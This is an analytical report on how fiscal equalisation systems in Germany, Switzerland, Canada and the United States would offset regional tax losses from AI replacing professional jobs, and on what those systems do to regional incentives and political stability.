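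A region that buys AI from California is in a weaker position. Suppose an insurer in Connecticut replaces 100 employees and spends part of the savings on software from San Francisco. Connecticut loses the tax on those salaries, while the software company's engineers pay California tax on their shares. Like Alder, Connecticut can still tax the part of the savings that stays with its own residents.

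Connecticut may also get some corporation tax from the software company, because many American states, including California, tax a company's profits according to where it makes its sales. But a fast-growing AI company may report little profit for years while its share price rises sharply, so the tax on its employees' shares can arrive long before Connecticut has any profit to tax.

Connecticut taxes its residents' profits when they sell AI shares. Swiss cantons, including Geneva, generally do not tax private investors' gains on shares. If a Genevan banker lost her job to AI but had made money on Nvidia shares, the canton would lose the tax on her salary and collect only wealth tax on the shares and income tax on the dividends.

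## Speed and cover compared

California's reserves would cover 52 per cent of the test shock in the first year, slightly more than Hesse would get back from German equalisation. But California would be spending its own savings, which would be gone by the third year, while Hesse would still get back 58 per cent every year. The table below shows how much of each year's loss the different systems replace, where year 0 is when the loss happens.

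| Region and programme | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Years 0 to 5 together | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse, VAT adjustment | just under 50% | 58% | 58% | 58% | about 56% | The other Länder |
| Ontario, Equalization | 0% | 20% | 42% | 42% | 22% | Five poorer provinces |
| Ontario, Fiscal Stabilization | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | Ottawa |
| Geneva, resource equalisation | 0% | 0% | 6% | 19% | 3% | Mainly the poorer cantons |
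| High-income US state, Medicaid formula | 0% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | Federal government |
| California, own reserves | 52% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% | California itself |

The percentages are shares of somewhat different sums, because each programme counts different revenue. Ontario's loss, for example, is 19.1 billion dollars a year under Equalization but 12.8 billion under Fiscal Stabilization. The 25 per cent from Fiscal Stabilization is for year 0 but could arrive much later, as Alberta's payment for 2020-21 did.

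### Why Germany is faster

Germany can base equalisation payments on current revenue because federal law sets nearly all the Länder's tax rates. If Hesse collects less income tax, its tax base must have shrunk, so the finance ministry can work from the receipts and correct the payments every quarter. Swiss cantons and Canadian provinces set their own rates, so a drop in receipts might simply reflect a tax cut. Their formulas therefore use data on the tax base, which take years to collect. Germany's formula also lags for local business and property taxes, because their rates vary.

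Switzerland and Canada both average three years of data, so their full response to a loss comes two years after the first.

A formula's speed is separate from how much of a loss it eventually replaces. The slow Swiss formula gives Geneva little but would make up nearly all of a loss in Jura. In Canada, Equalization has a fixed total, and the quicker Fiscal Stabilization program has a low limit per resident. A high-income American state depends on a vote in Congress for almost all of its help.

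Geneva would gain more from German speed at first and more from the German replacement share in the long run. If it received its 19 per cent from year 0, it would recover 19 per cent of its losses over the first six years. If it received Hesse's 58 per cent on the Swiss timetable, it would recover only about 10 per cent over the same period, but from the eighth year on it would have received more money overall. The higher share therefore brings in more money if the loss is permanent, although the canton still has to get through the first seven years.

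### A large region

When a large region loses revenue, the national average falls too, which reduces the help the region receives and raises the cost to everyone else. The next table applies Germany's 63 per cent rate to regions of different sizes that each lose 100 euros per head.

| Region's share of the population | Region gets back, per head | Each person elsewhere loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62 | 0.6 |
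| 7.3% (Hesse) | 58 | 4.6 |
| 15.5% (Bavaria) | 53 | 9.8 |
| 39% (Ontario's share of Canada) | 38 | 25 |

A scheme like this can rescue a small region while taking very little from each person elsewhere. But if a region the size of Ontario lost 100 per head, people elsewhere would each give up 25, and the region would still bear most of its loss.

Canada's formula also replaces a smaller share of a loss when the province is larger. If Prince Edward Island, which has less than half a per cent of the population, lost a tenth of its tax capacity, Equalization would eventually replace nearly all of the loss. If Ontario lost a tenth, it would get back 42 per cent of it, and the increase in its payment would take up 29 per cent of the whole programme.

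### Professional hubs that fall together

AI would probably hit places with similar industries at the same time. On the 2025 figures, if Hesse, Bavaria and Hamburg each lost a tenth of their own counted revenue, about 11.5 billion euros in total, Hamburg would become a recipient and Hesse's contribution would fall by about 1.46 billion euros. That reduction would offset 46 per cent of Hesse's loss, compared with 58 per cent if only Hesse lost revenue.

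The other thirteen Länder would pay about 5.4 billion euros for this, including nearly a billion from Baden-Württemberg. North Rhine-Westphalia, which received 1.0 billion in 2025, would have to pay about half a billion, although its own tax revenue had not changed.

Swiss hubs would be less affected by each other's losses. If Geneva and Zurich both lost a tenth of their tax base, Geneva would still get back about 18 per cent of its loss. Adding Zug would barely change this, because it has only about 130,000 inhabitants. The falling national average makes Geneva richer by comparison, but it also cuts what the poorer cantons may claim, so the payer cantons share a smaller bill.

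Equalisation would still replace 42 per cent of Ontario's lost revenue if revenue in Alberta and British Columbia fell too. In all three countries, regions with few professional jobs to lose would bear much of the cost.

### A loss across the whole country

Equalisation covers a region's loss only relative to other regions' losses. For each percentage point of revenue that the other Länder lose, the share of Hesse's loss that equalisation replaces drops by about 4.6 points. If Hesse lost a tenth of its revenue and the others a twentieth of theirs, Hesse would get back 35 per cent of its loss.

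These figures do not include any fall in VAT revenue. If VAT revenue also fell by a tenth, Hesse would lose another 1.1 billion euros. Equalisation would return almost none of it, because every Land would lose the same amount per inhabitant.

In Switzerland, a loss of a tenth in every canton would leave all the resource indices unchanged. Payments would shrink by a tenth along with the average, so Geneva would pay 54 million francs less while losing 795 million.

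| Share of the loss replaced | Region falls alone | Hubs fall together | Every region falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse | 58% | 46% | 12% |
| Geneva | 19% | about 18% | 7% |
| Ontario, Equalization | 42% | 42% | 9% |
| Ontario, Fiscal Stabilization (first year only) | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Only Fiscal Stabilization gives the same protection in all three cases, because it compares a province with its own previous year.

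The United States does almost the reverse of equalisation. Congress has helped the states when nearly all of them were in trouble, but it did not do the same for North Dakota when its revenue fell alone. If AI reduced revenue everywhere and hit professional hubs hardest, a hub would need protection against both the general fall and its own larger loss. Of the four countries, only Canada has a standing programme for each.

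### How much of a regional loss do federations share?

Economists have studied this question since the late 1980s, when European governments were planning a common currency and wanted to know how the United States managed with one. Most measured household incomes, but the test shock concerns government budgets.

Sala-i-Martin and Sachs (1991), in *Fiscal Federalism and Optimum Currency Areas*, divided the United States into nine regions and compared each region's income, federal taxes and federal transfers per head with the national average to remove the effect of national booms and slumps. They then estimated how much taxes and transfers changed with a region's relative income. Because lower taxes can raise income, they repeated the estimates using only the income changes they could predict from the price of oil, the value of the dollar and national growth, which affect regions differently.

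When a region's relative income fell by 1 per cent, its federal tax payments fell by about 1.35 per cent, because people with higher incomes pay higher rates. For each dollar of lost income, residents paid about 34 cents less in federal tax and received about 6 cents more in transfers. They therefore bore about 60 cents of the loss.

*Fiscal Federalism in Germany* (Hepp and von Hagen, 2009) summarises the main criticism, which the economist Jürgen von Hagen made in 1992. Federal taxes always take more from rich regions than from poor ones, and they take less from any region that is having a bad year. Only the second effect insures against a slump, so an estimate that mixes the two is too high. Later studies that separated them put the insurance at 10 to 30 per cent of a regional income shock. The long-run redistribution was larger, and von Hagen estimated it at 47 per cent.

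*Channels of Interstate Risk Sharing* (Asdrubali, Sorensen and Yosha, 1996) uses US data from 1963 to 1990 to trace how a fall in a state's output affects its residents' consumption.

| After a 10% fall in a state's output, relative to other states | Fall that remains | Part absorbed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' income, after investments in other states | 6.1% | 39% |
| Income after federal taxes and transfers | 4.8% | 13% |
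| Consumption, after saving and borrowing | 2.5% | 23% |

The 13 per cent is a share of lost output, whereas the 40 cents in the dollar found by Sala-i-Martin and Sachs is a share of lost income. As a share of lost income, the 13 per cent becomes about 21 per cent, in the middle of the range from the later studies.

Gervais and Hosseini (2022, latest version March 2026) repeated the exercise for 1985 to 2022 in *Risk Sharing across U.S. States and EU Countries*. Among US states, the federal government absorbed 8 per cent of a loss, capital markets 59 per cent, and saving and borrowing 11 per cent, which left 22 per cent unabsorbed. Between EU countries, transfers absorbed about 1 per cent of a loss, and about nine tenths of it reached consumers.

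### German budgets and German households

Equalisation appears to make little difference in studies of household income. *Fiscal Federalism and Interstate Risk Sharing* (Buettner, 2001) found that taxes and transfers absorbed about the same share of income shocks in West Germany as in the United States, although Germany had large transfers between its Länder.

Hepp and von Hagen explain why by also looking at Land budgets. They separated each Land's long-run average position, which shows redistribution, from its yearly departures from that average, which show insurance. From 1995 to 2006, the tax-sharing and equalisation system absorbed 19 per cent of shocks to a Land's income per head and 87 per cent of shocks to its tax revenue. Before 1995, it had protected Land revenue almost perfectly.

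The 87 per cent is well above the 58 per cent for Hesse, partly because the two figures are shares of different losses. Hepp and von Hagen count all the tax raised in a Land, so 40 of the 87 points are the part of the loss that falls on the federal government's share. Transfers provide the other 47 points, replacing 78 per cent of the remaining 60. Today's formula would replace 63 per cent for a payer such as Hesse and about 93 per cent for a recipient such as Berlin, measured in the same way as that 78 per cent, relative to the national average.

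*Interstate Risk Sharing in Germany* (Hepp and von Hagen, 2010) traces how shocks to a state's output affect consumption. The whole public sector, including social insurance, absorbed about half of a shock before 1995 and about a tenth afterwards. Equalisation itself typically absorbed less than 5 per cent. So if Frankfurt's banks replaced their analysts with AI, equalisation would help keep Hesse's schools open fairly well, but it would do little to make up for the analysts' lost income.

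### Does Canadian Equalization steady revenue?

Boadway and Hayashi (2003) found in *An Evaluation of the Stabilization Properties of Equalization in Canada* that Equalization could make provincial revenue less steady. They applied the formula then in force to personal income, business income and sales taxes in the seven provinces that received payments throughout 1967–1998, and compared how much each province's revenue-raising capacity varied from year to year with and without Equalization.

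Yearly changes were more volatile with Equalization in all seven provinces. The variance was 3.7 times as high in Newfoundland but only 7 per cent higher in Saskatchewan, and in three provinces the increase could have been due to chance. Volatility rose because payments depended on the gap between a province and the average of five provinces, including Ontario, and that average moved more than the recipient's own tax base did. When Ontario had a bad year, Newfoundland's payment fell even if nothing had changed in Newfoundland.

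Smart (2004), in *Equalization and Stabilization*, also found that recipients' revenue was more volatile with the programme, but drew a different conclusion. Much of the volatility came from risks the provinces shared, which no equalisation scheme can insure against. After allowing for these risks, he found that the programme significantly steadied provincial finances.

Both findings are consistent with the test shock. Equalization would insure Ontario by replacing 42 per cent of its loss, but that loss would also cut Quebec's payment by 5.7 billion dollars.

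Boadway and Hayashi suggested basing payments on a moving average of past national standards, so that the standard would change more slowly. Canada's present formula also averages each province's own tax base, which slows its response to a sudden loss. Averaging only the national standard would avoid most of that delay, although Ottawa would still need up-to-date figures for the province's tax base.

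### From recessions to a permanent loss

Most of these studies measure year-to-year changes, and much of what they find is the ordinary business cycle. Households, like regional governments, cannot make up for a permanent loss by borrowing, so in that case most of the 23 per cent that Asdrubali and colleagues credit to saving and borrowing would disappear.

Capital markets also give less protection over time. Gervais and Hosseini found that these markets absorbed 49 per cent of a change in a state's output over one year but only 27 per cent over five. If the federal share stayed at about 8 per cent and borrowing no longer helped, residents would eventually bear roughly two thirds of a loss.

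Residents would probably bear more of a regional slump if AI caused it. At least 85 per cent of the capital-market effect comes from companies, whose profits fall in a local slump while wages stay similar. Shareholders all over the country then take much of the loss. If a bank replaces its analysts with software, wages fall and profits rise, so those shareholders gain instead. State output might not fall at all, and the shock would then not appear in studies that start from a fall in output.

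Federal taxes are more dependable, since a region that stays poorer keeps paying less. For a permanent loss, critics' separate long-run estimates may be a better guide than the 10 to 30 per cent. But those estimates compare regions that have always been rich with regions that have always been poor, and a region that suddenly becomes poor might fare differently. Lower federal taxes also help residents without replacing the regional government's lost revenue.

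The findings on German Land revenue carry over best to a permanent loss, because the formula responds to the current year's revenue whether or not the loss is temporary. Slow formulas work better against a permanent loss than against a recession. After the 2008 crisis, payments to Ontario peaked when its economy was already growing again. After a permanent loss, the payments would also come late, but Ontario would still need them.

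## What equalisation does to incentives

If Hesse lost 100 million euros of its own tax revenue, German equalisation would replace 58 million. If Hesse later recovered the 100 million, it would have to give up the same 58 million. Because the formula treats losses and gains alike, a state with more protection against a collapse also keeps less of the revenue it recovers afterwards.

Suppose Hesse could recover 100 million euros in annual revenue by spending 50 million a year on attracting new firms. German public budgets as a whole would gain 50 million, but Hesse would keep only 42 million of the new revenue and so lose 8 million on the programme. On the same terms, Geneva, where equalisation replaces much less of any lost revenue, would keep 81 million of 100 million francs and gain 31 million.

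### What a region keeps of extra revenue

The next table shows the result of the same imaginary programme in other regions after equalisation payments have adjusted. The programme costs 50 and brings in 100, and the table assumes average tax rates.

| Region | Lost to equalisation, per 100 of extra revenue | Gain or loss on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta or British Columbia | 0 | +50 |
| Swiss canton with an index above 100 | 19 | +31 |
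| Swiss canton with an index of 90 | 45 | +5 |
| Ontario, after the test shock | about 45 | +5 |
| Hesse | 58 | −8 |
| Swiss canton with an index of 80 | 69 | −19 |
| Berlin | 87 | −37 |
| Prince Edward Island | nearly 100 | nearly −50 |
| Swiss canton with an index below 70 | 100 | −50 |

In all three countries, the regions that most need a larger tax base gain least from building one. In Canada, a province that receives equalisation loses a share of any extra tax revenue equal to one minus its share of the population, according to the formula in *The Incentive Effects of Equalization Grants on Fiscal Policy* (Ferede 2014). Quebec loses about 78 cents of each extra dollar, and Prince Edward Island loses almost all of it. A large recipient then gets some of the money back, because total grants are fixed and all recipients share what any one of them gives up.

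The Bundesrat calculated the share of extra tax revenue that Swiss cantons lose to equalisation for 2024 as 18.6 per cent for rich cantons and 100 per cent for the poorest. Actual shares differ because the formula assumes that every canton taxes at the average rate. A rich canton taxing at half that rate would collect 50 francs where the formula assumes 100 and still lose 18.6, or 37 per cent of what it collected. Uri and Glarus are poor and also have low taxes, and in recent years they have lost more than 100 per cent, so a new taxpayer could leave either canton worse off.

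Switzerland could lower these rates, but at a cost. The Bundesrat worked out what would happen if every poor canton faced the same rate.

| Swiss resource equalisation, 2024 | Rate on poor cantons | Guaranteed minimum, % of average | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present scale | up to 100% | 86.5 | 4.5 billion francs |
| Same rate for all, minimum kept | 61.2% | 86.5 | 1.4 billion more |
| Same rate for all, total kept | 46.6% | 81.4 | unchanged |

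The second option would also raise the rate on rich cantons to 24.5 per cent. The third would take up to 488 francs per head from the seven poorest cantons. The government judged both too expensive for the improvement they would bring.

### Tax rates

Equalisation can encourage a region that sets its own taxes to raise them, as Michael Smart explained in 1998. A small recipient province that taxes a base of 1,000 at the national average rate of 10 per cent collects 100. If it raises the rate to 11 per cent and some business leaves, shrinking the base to 950, it collects 104.50, a gain of only 4.50. But equalisation compensates the province for the lost 50 of tax base at the average rate of 10 per cent, which adds 5. The province gains 9.50, and other taxpayers fund more than half of that.

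Egger, Koethenbuerger and Smart put this into a simple model of local governments that want as much money as possible from taxes and grants together. Each government sets its rate so that:

tax rate = tax base ÷ sensitivity of the base + equalisation rate

The sensitivity of a region's tax base is the amount that leaves when the region raises its tax rate by one unit. The equalisation rate is the grant the region loses for each extra unit of base. When base leaves, the region's grant rises, and a higher equalisation rate makes that increase larger. A higher equalisation rate therefore leads to higher taxes.

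*Do Fiscal Transfers Alleviate Business Tax Competition?* (2007) tested the prediction on a reform in Lower Saxony, where municipalities set their own business tax rates, which averaged about 15.5 per cent. Before 1999, the state covered half of the gap between a municipality's tax capacity and its estimated need, then filled any remaining shortfall below 80 per cent of need. A municipality with less than 60 per cent of its need therefore lost all of any extra euro of tax capacity in reduced transfers, and one with between 60 and 100 per cent lost half. After a court struck this system down, both groups lost 75 cents.

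A court, not the municipalities, forced the reform, which cut the rate for the poorer group and raised it for the others. Taxes should therefore have fallen in the poorer group relative to the rest. Egger and colleagues compared 748 municipalities that had received the extra help at least once between 1994 and 1998 with 274 that had not. Both groups raised their taxes in the following years, but those that had received the help raised them by less, and by 2003 the gap had widened by about a quarter of a percentage point.

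The size of the effect depends on the method. A simple comparison may mislead because a municipality can influence which group it falls into. Matching each municipality with a similar one from the other group still gave an effect of 0.27 points. A second method, which models how municipalities end up in each group, gave about 1.2 points. The matched estimate describes the municipalities that received the extra help, and it uses a more direct comparison. It is small given that the two groups' equalisation rates had moved by 45 to 50 points relative to each other.

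There is also evidence from Canadian provinces and German Länder. Ferede studied the ten provinces from 1981 to 2008 and found that those receiving equalisation set higher taxes on businesses and personal income. He estimated that if Ottawa replaced Equalization with grants unrelated to tax capacity, each extra 100 dollars per head of such grants would be associated with a business tax rate 2.6 percentage points lower and a personal income tax rate 0.26 points lower. With only ten provinces, one of them can strongly affect the results. Part of the effect on income tax disappeared when he left out Quebec, which is large enough that raising its own taxes raises the national average rate and therefore its own payment. In Germany, Buettner and Krause predict that a Land under full equalisation sets its tax on property purchases about 1.3 percentage points higher than it otherwise would.

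Higher taxes are not necessarily bad. When regions compete for firms by cutting taxes, they take tax base from one another, and all may end up with less revenue than they want. Equalisation restrains this competition by making tax cuts less rewarding. Egger and colleagues point out that Germany's federal corporate tax rate on retained profits fell from 56 per cent in 1980 to 26.25 per cent in 2001, while municipal business tax rates did not fall on average. They suggest equalisation as one possible explanation, though comparing two trends cannot establish it. After a revenue collapse, equalisation could also stop struggling regions from bidding against one another for the same AI company.

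### Tax collection

German Länder have little control over tax rates, but they employ the tax inspectors. Suppose an extra inspector costs Hesse 80,000 euros a year and brings in 150,000 euros of Land revenue. After equalisation, Hesse keeps 63,000 euros of that revenue and is 17,000 euros worse off. The federal government receives the same share of income tax as the Länder, so it would gain from her work without paying her salary.

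Baretti, Huber and Lichtblau (2000), in *A Tax on Tax Revenue*, looked for this effect in ten western Länder from 1970 to 1998. They simulated the equalisation rules for each year and calculated how much of an extra mark of income tax each Land would lose. In 1998 the share lost ranged from 43 per cent in Schleswig-Holstein to 92 per cent in the Saarland, with Hesse at 81. These rates include the federal government's ordinary share of income tax, so they overstate the effect of equalisation alone.

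Länder with higher rates collected less income and corporation tax relative to their economies, after allowing for commuters, average incomes and changes in federal tax law. For each extra percentage point on the rate, tax revenue was lower by 0.0059 per cent of regional output. The average rate was 78 per cent and average revenue was 4.67 per cent of output, so Baretti and colleagues estimated that revenue would be about 10 per cent higher if the rate were zero. No reform of equalisation could bring the rate to zero, because the federal government would still take its share.

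The result is also fragile. When the economists compared each Land only with itself over time, the effect shrank by more than two thirds and could have been due to chance. They attributed this to a Land's rate hardly changing from year to year, but their summary figures show a fair amount of change, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points within Länder against 11.3 points between them. The effect returned when they used another method, which draws on variation both within and between Länder. Ferede reviews the literature and calls the evidence weak, which seems right.

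In the study, Bremen and the Saarland, which were close to insolvency in the 1990s, collected noticeably more tax than their circumstances predicted, although each kept less than a tenth of any extra revenue. This is encouraging for a region in trouble, because it suggests that financial distress can lead a government to put more effort into collecting tax even when equalisation takes most of the gain.

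Later work supports the theory. *Fiscal Equalization and Tax Enforcement*, by Bönke, Schröder and Jochimsen, models Länder that can choose how fully to use their tax base, and shows that a Land has reason to tax its residents more lightly when it keeps less of the revenue.

### Moving away or staying

The economists Robin Boadway and Frank Flatters argued in 1982 that equalisation can also encourage people to live where they are most productive. Suppose a lawyer would earn 60,000 in a weak region and 58,000 in a rich one, but the rich region can offer her public services worth 5,000 more for the same taxes. If she moves, the country loses 2,000 of output. The 5,000 adds nothing to national income, because she is sharing in revenue from other people's tax base. Equalisation narrows the difference in services, so fewer people move for that reason.

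Thomas Courchene, another Canadian economist, argued that transfers delay adjustment. If the lawyer loses her job and could earn only 35,000 where she is, both she and the country would gain from her moving to the job at 58,000. Transfers that keep the weak region's schools open and its public payroll intact make it easier for her to stay.

In a region that lost its professional work, equalisation should help keep people who could still do well there, but it might also discourage some who could not from leaving. The second effect is probably modest. In the American areas that Feler and Senses studied, people did not leave in noticeable numbers, even though transfers barely responded to the loss. Family, friends and the price of housing elsewhere can keep people in place without equalisation. Equalisation would not restore the lawyer's own pay, either.

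### Growth bonuses and other motives

Germany tries to reward growth directly, through the 12 per cent bonus for Länder whose taxes grow faster than average. If Hesse's taxes recovered in a single year while taxes in the other Länder stayed flat, Hesse would keep about 49 cents of each extra euro of Land tax in that year instead of 42. The next year, with no further growth, it would keep 42 cents again.

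The bonus for above-average tax growth is small and doesn't necessarily reward effort. In 2025 it let Bavaria leave 223.5 million euros out of its fiscal capacity, the most of any Land, according to the Bundesministerium der Finanzen. Hesse left out 10.3 million. The bonus reduced Bavaria's contribution of 11.7 billion by about 1 per cent at most. The size of the bonus implies that Bavaria's taxes grew by about 1.9 billion more than they would have at the average rate. Inheritance tax alone had jumped by 3.9 billion, so Bavaria probably owed its bonus to a few very large estates. The eastern Länder have qualified most often, mainly because they started from a low base. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern has qualified in 17 years since 2005.

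More importantly, governments want growth for reasons other than revenue. Suppose a region takes a tenth of wages in tax and a new firm pays 100 million in wages. Under Hesse's rate, the government keeps 4.2 million of the 10 million in tax, but the employees still have their pay. Voters care about those jobs, and few know the equalisation rate.

The Bundesrat concluded that the incentives in resource equalisation play a fairly minor part in cantonal tax decisions, which parliaments and voters make on political grounds. Several poor cantons cut their taxes although they had little to gain. The Bundesrat noted an exception when a canton negotiates tax relief with a particular company, because officials then regularly check how the company would affect equalisation payments.

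That is a government's judgement of its own system, and the statistical studies do find effects. Both can be right, because a canton may ignore the formula when it debates its income tax but consult it carefully when a single company asks for a deal to move there. The second case matters most to a region trying to rebuild.

### Rebuilding after automation

Nobody has studied how equalisation changes a region's response to losing professional work to AI, so the following points are inferences from the rules and the studies above.

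Retraining is the clearest case of a project that is worthwhile for the country but not for the region's budget. Suppose Hesse retrains redundant bank staff, and their new jobs bring in an extra 100 euros of income tax. The federal government gets 42.50 euros, the Land 42.50 and the municipalities 15. Equalisation then redistributes part of Hesse's share.

| Who ends up with the extra 100 euros of income tax | Euros |
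|---|---|
| Hesse and its municipalities | about 26 |
| The other fifteen Länder | about 41 |
| Federal government, after paying larger top-ups | about 33 |

If Hesse had to pay the full cost of retraining courses, it would run too few, because the federal government and the other Länder together would receive nearly three times as much from them as Hesse would. This is a good argument for federal funding of retraining.

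Economic theory predicts that recipients will neglect spending that enlarges the tax base, such as schools and roads, but the evidence is mixed. Ferede found that an extra dollar of Equalization was associated with 64 cents more provincial spending. There were clear increases for health, housing and aid to industry, but no clear increase for education. He also describes a German study by Sebastian Hauptmeier, in which municipalities with larger equalisation payments devoted a smaller share of their budgets to schools and roads. Neither study examined retraining.

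In Germany, the incentive to rebuild revenue would be weakest after the worst collapse. Hesse would keep 42 cents of each extra euro as long as it remained a payer, but about 14 if it had lost much more than 22 per cent of its own counted revenue and qualified for federal top-ups. By contrast, a Swiss canton in Geneva's position would keep 81 centimes of each extra franc as a payer and about 95 if it had fallen only just below the average, because the Swiss system compensates small shortfalls very little.

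Tax holidays for AI companies would carry a particular risk in Switzerland because the equalisation formula counts profits whether or not the canton taxes them. Suppose a company makes a profit of 100 million francs in Geneva, and the canton and its municipalities waive all tax on it. At current weights and rates, the formula would still attribute about 9.7 million francs of revenue to Geneva and raise its contribution by about 1.8 million a year. A canton with a resource index below 70 that offered the same holiday would lose the full 9.7 million in equalisation payments. Before tax year 2020, when the formula gave ordinary profits the same weight as wages, the cost would have been about three times as high.

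### A new regional tax on AI

A region might instead try to tax the software that replaced its lawyers, for example with a levy on firms' AI spending. Whether it could keep the money would depend on the equalisation formula.

A Swiss canton could probably impose a levy on AI spending without raising its equalisation contribution. The Bundesrat explains that resource potential is based on incomes and profits as the federal income tax defines them, so the levy would not enter the calculation. If the levy drove some firms away, the canton's counted tax base would fall, and its contribution would eventually fall a little too.

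Germany's equalisation law lists the revenues that count towards a Land's fiscal capacity, so a new tax would not count until the Bundestag added it to the list. A Land would first need the power to levy such a tax. To have an extra billion euros to spend, Hesse would have to raise about 2.4 billion through taxes that the formula counts at their actual yield, but only one billion through a tax it ignores.

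Canada's formula discourages new taxes less, because it applies national average rates to each province's tax base. If Ottawa assigned the levy to the business income base, a small province that introduced it would barely change the average rate and would keep nearly all of the proceeds. A large recipient such as Quebec could even receive a larger equalisation payment, since its levy would raise the average rate applied to its weak business tax base.

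Regions would therefore have a reason to prefer the taxes that the formula counts least. They could tax AI because equalisation counts that revenue less, even where a tax on profits or consumption would do less harm.

### What delays do to the incentive

When the formula responds slowly, a region keeps all the revenue from its recovery for a few years. Geneva would pay nothing extra on new revenue until the fourth year after receiving it. A cantonal government that looked only three years ahead would have as much reason to attract firms as it would without equalisation.

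A government that looked further ahead would gain less from the delay. Geneva's 19 per cent arrives on average five years late. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that is equivalent to about 15 per cent paid at once, and Ontario's 45 per cent after the test shock would be equivalent to about 39 per cent. Delay therefore strengthens the incentives of politicians facing an election much more than it raises the long-run return on a university or a railway.

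The delay also adds risk. A canton that attracts a booming AI company and loses it three years later will start paying for the boom after the company has left, as Geneva paid in 2026 for the profits of 2022. Saving for that bill would shrink the apparent advantage.

### Cover without the disincentive

Ferede recommends replacing Equalization with grants unrelated to tax capacity. This would remove the disincentive, since a recipient province would keep any extra revenue in full, but the province would also lose its insurance because its grant would not rise after a revenue collapse.

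A payment could protect a region's budget without weakening its incentive to rebuild its tax base if the amount depended on something the region cannot influence. A government could base the payment on each region's exposure to AI, using the method Feler and Senses used to measure exposure to Chinese imports. If employment in law and banking fell by a fifth across the country, each region would receive money in proportion to the number of lawyers and bankers it had before the fall. A region that quickly helped them into other work would keep both the payment and the new tax revenue.

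Such a payment would sometimes go to a region whose law firms were unharmed, and give too little to one whose banks had closed while banks elsewhere survived. It would also require a national fall in employment, so a fairly small region would receive very little if the collapse were confined to it.

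## Whether the systems survive political strain

The calculations so far assume that the rules stay the same while a region's revenue collapses. But Hesse's test shock would add about 308 million euros a year to Bavaria's contribution, and Ontario's would take 5.7 billion dollars a year from Quebec. Governments have sued, held referendums and demanded compensation over equalisation, sometimes over smaller sums.

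### Germany: payers in court

Germany's payer Länder cannot win a vote on equalisation on their own. The law needs the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the Land governments vote, and consent takes 35 of its 69 votes. The four payers, Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg, Hesse and Hamburg, have 20 votes, and the twelve recipients have 49.

Payers have therefore gone to the Federal Constitutional Court. Majority rule would leave an outvoted minority of Länder without effective institutional protection, according to *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Entlastung der Länder und ihrer Kommunen* (2026), a briefing by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) that draws on a 1986 judgment. In 1999, after Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and Hesse had sued, the court ordered lawmakers to write general principles for equalisation before they knew how much each Land would raise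 in the coming years, and to set the amounts only later. The delay was meant to make it hard for a government to predict whether a principle would help or hurt it.

The court did not say how long the delay between the two laws should be, and lawmakers left just over three months. The principles law dates from 9 September 2001 and the equalisation law from 20 December. Everyone already knew then that Bavaria was rich and Saxony poor. Governments may be less sure of their future positions now, because nobody knows which professional hubs will gain from AI and which will lose. That uncertainty would make this a good time to agree on insurance.

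The 2001 law was due to expire at the end of 2019. Bavaria and Hesse sued again in 2013, but dropped the case after the federal government and all sixteen Länder agreed on new rules in October 2016. The federal government made the agreement possible by promising the Länder about 9.5 billion euros a year, enough to leave every Land better off.

Bavaria went back to court in July 2023 over rules it had accepted. It has paid nearly 140 billion euros into the system over the decades and received about 3.4 billion, up to the early 1990s, according to Freistaat Bayern's *FÜRACKER* (2026), a statement from its finance minister. Adding up euros from different decades exaggerates the contrast, because a mark in 1960 bought far more than its equivalent does today, but Bavaria has still paid much more than it received.

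In March 2026 the court announced that it would decide the case that year, but no ruling had been reported by early December. A victory for Bavaria would probably not stop payments at once, because in 1999 the court let the old law stay in force for up to five more years while lawmakers wrote a new one.

### Relief for the payers

While the case was pending, the federal government offered to relieve the payers by cutting their contributions by 400 million euros a year from 2026 to 2029 (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Entlastung der Länder und ihrer Kommunen*, 2026). Both chambers approved the bill in July (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Entlastung der Länder und ihrer Kommunen*, 2026).

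The law lowers the 63 per cent rate on payers so that they save 400 million euros in total. On 2025 figures, the rate falls to about 61.7 per cent. Bavaria saves 233 million euros, Hesse and Baden-Württemberg 80 million each, and Hamburg 7 million. Recipients lose the same 400 million from their VAT additions, and the federal government makes up the loss through larger top-ups.

| Per 100 euros of a recipient's shortfall | Until 2025 | 2026 to 2029 |
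|---|---|---|
| VAT addition, paid by other Länder | 63.0 | 61.7 |
| General top-up, paid by the federal government | 29.6 | 30.9 |
| Total | 92.6 | 92.6 |

The relief for paying states slightly weakens their own insurance, because at a lower contribution rate they also save less when their revenue falls. In the test shock, Hesse would get back about 57 per cent of its loss instead of 58. This effect would be much larger if Bavaria won a large cut in the rate.

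The federal government also gives 250 million euros a year to weaker Länder whose municipalities have built up large short-term debts. North Rhine-Westphalia gets 164 million of this. The federal government spends about 350 million more to relieve the eastern Länder of pension costs inherited from East Germany. The whole package costs about a billion euros a year.

Bavaria called its share, about 2 per cent of what it pays, a drop in the ocean and kept its lawsuit going.

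### What payers can demand after 2030

The 2016 agreement also produced a constitutional clause, Article 143f, that lets the federal government, the Bundestag or any three Länder together demand new negotiations after 31 December 2030. If no new law is in force five years after the demand, the equalisation law lapses, which could happen in early 2036 at the earliest.

Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and Hesse could make this demand without anyone else. A lapse would hurt all sides, because the same law divides VAT between the federal government and the Länder. The constitution would still require reasonable equalisation, so a new formula would be needed. Payers can therefore use the clause to force talks, but it doesn't free them from paying.

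Paying Länder have also started to discuss attaching conditions to equalisation. In September 2026 the far-right AfD won the election in Saxony-Anhalt, and the Left Party came within reach of leading Berlin's government. According to n-tv's *Söder will Berlin und Sachsen-Anhalt den Geldhahn zudrehen* (2026), Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, at first rejected using equalisation as a punishment, but by October he was planning with other payers an "extremism clause" that would withhold money from Länder led by either party. Berlin alone received 6.1 billion euros in VAT additions and general top-ups in 2025.

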